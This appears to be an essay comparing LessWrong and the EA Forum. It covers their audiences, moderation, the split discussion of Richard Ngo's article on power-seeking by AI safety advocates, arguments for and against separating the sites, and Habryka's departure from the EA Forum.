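In April 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* asked whether people should put far more resources into governance and outreach. It also considered that this effort might already be under way but discussed in places its writers hadn't found.

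Habryka disputed the premise of *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* in a reply to the post. He guessed that about 15% of submissions to LessWrong were about governance and outreach, which would make it the site's second-biggest subject, slightly behind technical alignment. He then went through a set of posts tagged "AI", recorded the results in a public spreadsheet, and reported that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% might be.

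Habryka counted anything relevant to AI policy, even if policy was not its main subject. He included a news roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reasoning that these roundups nearly always discuss policy. A stricter count would be lower, but even half of his 34% would be a lot of posts for a subject that is said to belong on another site.

Another commenter asked who was meant by "LessWrong". Half of the site's users never write posts. The organisation behind the site had just helped publish *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and hosted a conference on AI. Several of the users with the most karma, including Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz, already did a lot of outreach.

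One of the people who made the complaint replied that they had really been asking about the front page. They found a friend's explanation convincing: many of the most capable people had already moved into governance and had little need to impress other LessWrong users. The commenter thought this a bit cynical, but agreed that posting on LessWrong might not help their plans. *AI 2027* probably had more influence as a separate website with a short address than it would have had as a forum post.

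A researcher who wants to reach legislators may publish on neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum, so the number of governance posts on those sites is a poor measure of how much governance work people are doing.

### Audiences and moderation

The EA Forum's list for 2026 has far more on animal welfare, global health and the movement's own institutions. Its highest-scoring post was about CEA's response to sexual harassment. On LessWrong, popular posts unrelated to AI safety included short stories, an essay on the illnesses children catch at daycare and an analysis of how long caffeine lasts in the body.

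Some EA Forum users find the site too formal. When Cheng set out a strategy for the forum in early 2025, one commenter replied that the site had the dry tone of academic papers and that posting there sometimes felt like having to act like a robot. Another also found it intimidating but didn't want this to change, because they thought specialised communities need some protection from casual posting.

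To protect the site, LessWrong's moderators are stricter than the EA Forum's, and they keep a public list of the posts they have rejected. Cheng described the EA Forum's moderation in early 2025 as very hands-off and asked whether the forum should copy LessWrong's system. By the time she left CEA, she was convinced that it should.

She expected rejections to reduce the number of people posting, at least at first, but she preferred a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one more like the rest of the internet. She thought the relaxed approach of 2021 no longer suited the site because she no longer trusted its users to correct problems themselves. Arguments and scandals attracted the most activity and produced the worst comment sections.

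The two audiences can respond differently to the same article. Abramovitch's attack on funding for forecasting had 401 points and 94 comments on LessWrong, and 204 points and 34 comments on the EA Forum. By contrast, a post about international cooperation on AI got little attention on LessWrong and a more interesting debate on the EA Forum, as recalled by its writer, who later joined the UK's AI Safety Institute.

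### One article and its two discussions

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Richard Ngo described people in AI safety as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that they tended to do things that greatly increased their power, whatever their motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants.

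Ngo expected outsiders to resist whatever the motives, since they can't easily check them. He thought they already were, citing public criticism of billionaire funding and a movement for faster AI development that had formed around open-source models. He recommended more work that others would see as legitimate, such as informing the public. He also thought it was becoming more important for decision-makers to be generally competent, and less important for them to be already worried about AI.

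Ngo published the article on both forums. The EA Forum copy got 64 points and five comments, including an automatic summary and a reply from Ngo. The LessWrong copy got dozens of comments but was not among the site's 50 highest-scoring posts of 2024, which required about 267 points.

The few people who commented on the EA Forum mostly accepted the diagnosis and discussed the remedy. Will Aldred suggested that AI safety advocates could also get better at winning power struggles, which he admitted was uncooperative but thought worth pursuing to some degree. Lukas Gloor argued that people who still dismissed AI risk were somewhat likely to lack important kinds of competence. Ngo replied that those who took the risk seriously usually lacked other kinds, because people who are good at abstract ideas are often less good at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations.

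On LessWrong the objections were more hostile and challenged the basis of the argument. The first was about Ngo's job at OpenAI, which the original version didn't mention. One commenter said OpenAI would probably benefit if AI safety advocates had less influence, and another said the company was seeking more power than any group in history. Ngo added a disclosure and a note acknowledging that AI companies seek power too.

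Others doubted that Ngo could know the movement was more power-seeking than most. One asked whether he had compared it with the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one. Ngo replied that he had never claimed certainty and had given three reasons to expect a difference: the movement's focus on results, sense of urgency and concentration on elites.

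Habryka objected to treating AI safety as a single group. He argued that Lightcone and MIRI did not share a power base with most of the effective altruists working on alignment in Berkeley, and that Open Philanthropy was not allowed to fund Lightcone. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that Episcopalians have little to do with Baptists, a distinction that matters much more to insiders than to outsiders.

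A later reviewer gave the LessWrong copy of Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of zero. The reviewer thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States once voters cared about it. In the reviewer's view, cooperative behaviour would not prevent this, and advocates would have to accept some polarisation to get enough public attention to pass laws.

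Someone who read only the EA Forum copy would have seen Ngo's disclosure, which appears in both copies, but not the argument that led to it. One EA Forum user who picked the article as one of the best of 2024 told people working in the field to read the LessWrong comments as well.

### The case for closer links

Rockwell started the main discussion of these questions in 2023, by asking EA Forum users whether the heavy linking with LessWrong affected how people there wrote and gave rationalists too much influence. (Rationalists are the people who share LessWrong's interest in better reasoning.)

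One commenter wanted LessWrong to have more influence on effective altruism. This person thought effective altruism was at its best when it applied LessWrong's high standards of reasoning to altruistic goals, and worried that the two were growing apart. When somebody asked for examples of good and bad reasoning among effective altruists, nobody in that part of the discussion gave any.

The practical argument has better evidence. Ngo's article shows how much readers could miss without the cross-posting tool's link to the other discussion. A user in Rockwell's thread said that even without the tool, people who disliked LessWrong would see its articles on the EA Forum, because authors would copy them by hand. The tool at least labels cross-posts clearly.

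### The case for separation

Several people preferred to keep some distance between the sites because the sites had different readers. One, who wrote for both, pointed out that some writing was meant for only one audience. This writer also thought the sites were already quite separate, since their moderation, commenters and subjects mostly differed.

The sharpest criticism was of LessWrong's intellectual habits. One commenter found its writers overconfident, fond of jargon, and inclined to overrate their own community relative to outside experts. On subjects the commenter knew fairly well, such as neuroscience and global health, LessWrong discussions seemed obviously wrong and poorly argued. The commenter was unsure about the AI discussions, but had occasionally seen people who knew that field well make similar criticisms. The commenter also said that people on LessWrong used the word "epistemics",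 meaning how well someone reasons, to quickly dismiss views they didn't share.

This would be a good reason for separation if it were true of most LessWrong writing, but the commenter called it an overall impression and admitted to avoiding much of the site. Losing the LessWrong writers the commenter admired would be "a true loss".

Another critic, who called the site "cringe", disliked its indifference to how things look to outsiders, its long research posts that are hard to check, and its heavy use of expected-value calculations, which multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. A commenter who couldn't remember seeing such a calculation on LessWrong replied that effective altruists had made them popular. The critic also blamed karma-weighted voting for creating an echo chamber, but both forums use that system, and separating them would not remove it.

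Another argument for separation concerns the interests of effective altruism. In a later EA Forum discussion, one user suggested that AI safety and effective altruism should grow into separate fields. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had written that AI safety was now large enough to have its own movement, as global health and animal welfare already did. He feared that without this separation, AI safety would end up "eating EA".

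A commenter in that discussion thought newcomers who saw a forum full of AI posts would conclude that the movement was no longer for people like them. In the sample from early 2026, about half the posts were still on subjects other than AI. But in March 2026, a post warning that discussion of global health and development was slowly dying on the forum got 239 points, so many users evidently shared the concern.

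### Distance as protection for LessWrong

One commenter in Rockwell's thread liked the existing distance for nearly the opposite reason. The commenter put the chance of effective altruists doing "something crazy which destroys the movement" at 10–15% over the next 50 years. LessWrong users would then have to start a replacement, the commenter argued, and couldn't if the disaster had also taken down their site. The commenter thought LessWrong users were less likely to cause such a disaster because they had less money, fewer people and better reasoning.

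The number is only a guess, but the risk of damage by association was easy to imagine. The thread appeared within months of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. LessWrong and the EA Forum already have separate databases and owners, so CEA could close the EA Forum without affecting LessWrong's content. This separation does much less to protect LessWrong's reputation, because outsiders often see the two groups as one, as Ngo later argued.

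### Habryka leaves the EA Forum

In early 2025 Habryka, the head of Lightcone, announced that he was deactivating his EA Forum account. He had worked at CEA in 2015 and had become one of the forum's best-known critics of the movement's leadership. In 2024 he had written that most effective altruist community building was probably harmful, and that he wished the movement would disband or, ideally, reform. He had also spent about 40% of his time over a year and a half trying to reform it.

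In his farewell, he described the loss of an independent intellectual community that had been open to leadership from "any internet weirdo" who wanted to do good. He thought a closed group of leaders with few intellectual achievements now set its direction, and that too much of its funding came from one large foundation. He no longer saw how arguments or data on the forum could change what happened in AI safety research, AI policy or the movement's own governance. In his view, people who tried to hold others to account mostly ended up miserable and alone. He still thought the forum could be saved, and encouraged Cheng to take it out of CEA and raise money for it independently.

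Cheng replied that discussions on the forum did lead to real change, although it was hard to say how much. She knew of at least two cases in which a powerful person outside the movement had acted on something they read there. Many influential people inside the movement also still read the forum, even if they had no time to write on it, and often felt unable to ignore criticism.

This last point did not reassure one commenter, who agreed with much of what Habryka said. The commenter thought it was bad if leaders had to respond to popular criticism whether or not it was any good. Cheng accepted that this was not ideal, but would rather allow too much criticism than too little.

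The evidence doesn't settle their disagreement, partly because they were talking about different things. Cheng gave no details of her two cases. The forum's user survey has more examples, including a reader who changed where to donate after the forum's 2023 discussions and another who found a job through a post. These examples show effects on individual decisions, but Habryka's complaint was about the direction of AI safety and the conduct of the movement's leaders, and none of the published examples clearly bears on that.

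His departure did not end cooperation between the two teams, and Cheng expected it to continue behind the scenes. But the person in charge of LessWrong no longer took part in public discussion on the EA Forum, where he had often answered questions about both sites.

### LessWrong as the most important AI forum

In April 2026 Habryka published an essay on LessWrong warning people not to conquer what they cannot defend. A commenter couldn't see why he was worried about the site. The commenter thought the critical period for AI would last at most five years and that LessWrong would remain the most important forum on the subject throughout, and cited Wikipedia as evidence that an online community could stay faithful to its founders' aims for much longer than that.

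Habryka agreed that LessWrong would probably keep its position unless he closed it or built a competitor himself, and said this was what concerned him. He rejected the comparison with Wikipedia, which he thought had gone wrong about ten years earlier. Another participant argued that political takeovers of this kind are hard to resist because they happen gradually and leave little evidence. Habryka also thought it would be "extreme hubris" to stop planning beyond five years. His median estimate for truly transformative AI was about seven years away.

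The commenter still didn't understand how a change of culture could damage LessWrong's mission, apart from new users flooding the site with poor interpretability research. One answer is that it could do so through moderators and voters. If many AI researchers depend on one site, the people who decide what to promote or reject there strongly influence which ideas the field takes seriously, and a group that gained enough karma could gradually acquire some of that influence.

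A strong EA Forum would reduce this dependence, so even people who dislike effective altruism have a reason to want the forum to survive. It could probably host more of the discussion of governance, careers and funding, which already interest its readers. Technical alignment research would be harder to move there because it gets so few votes. A new alignment journal, which a group of researchers announced in March 2026, may be a more realistic alternative for that research.
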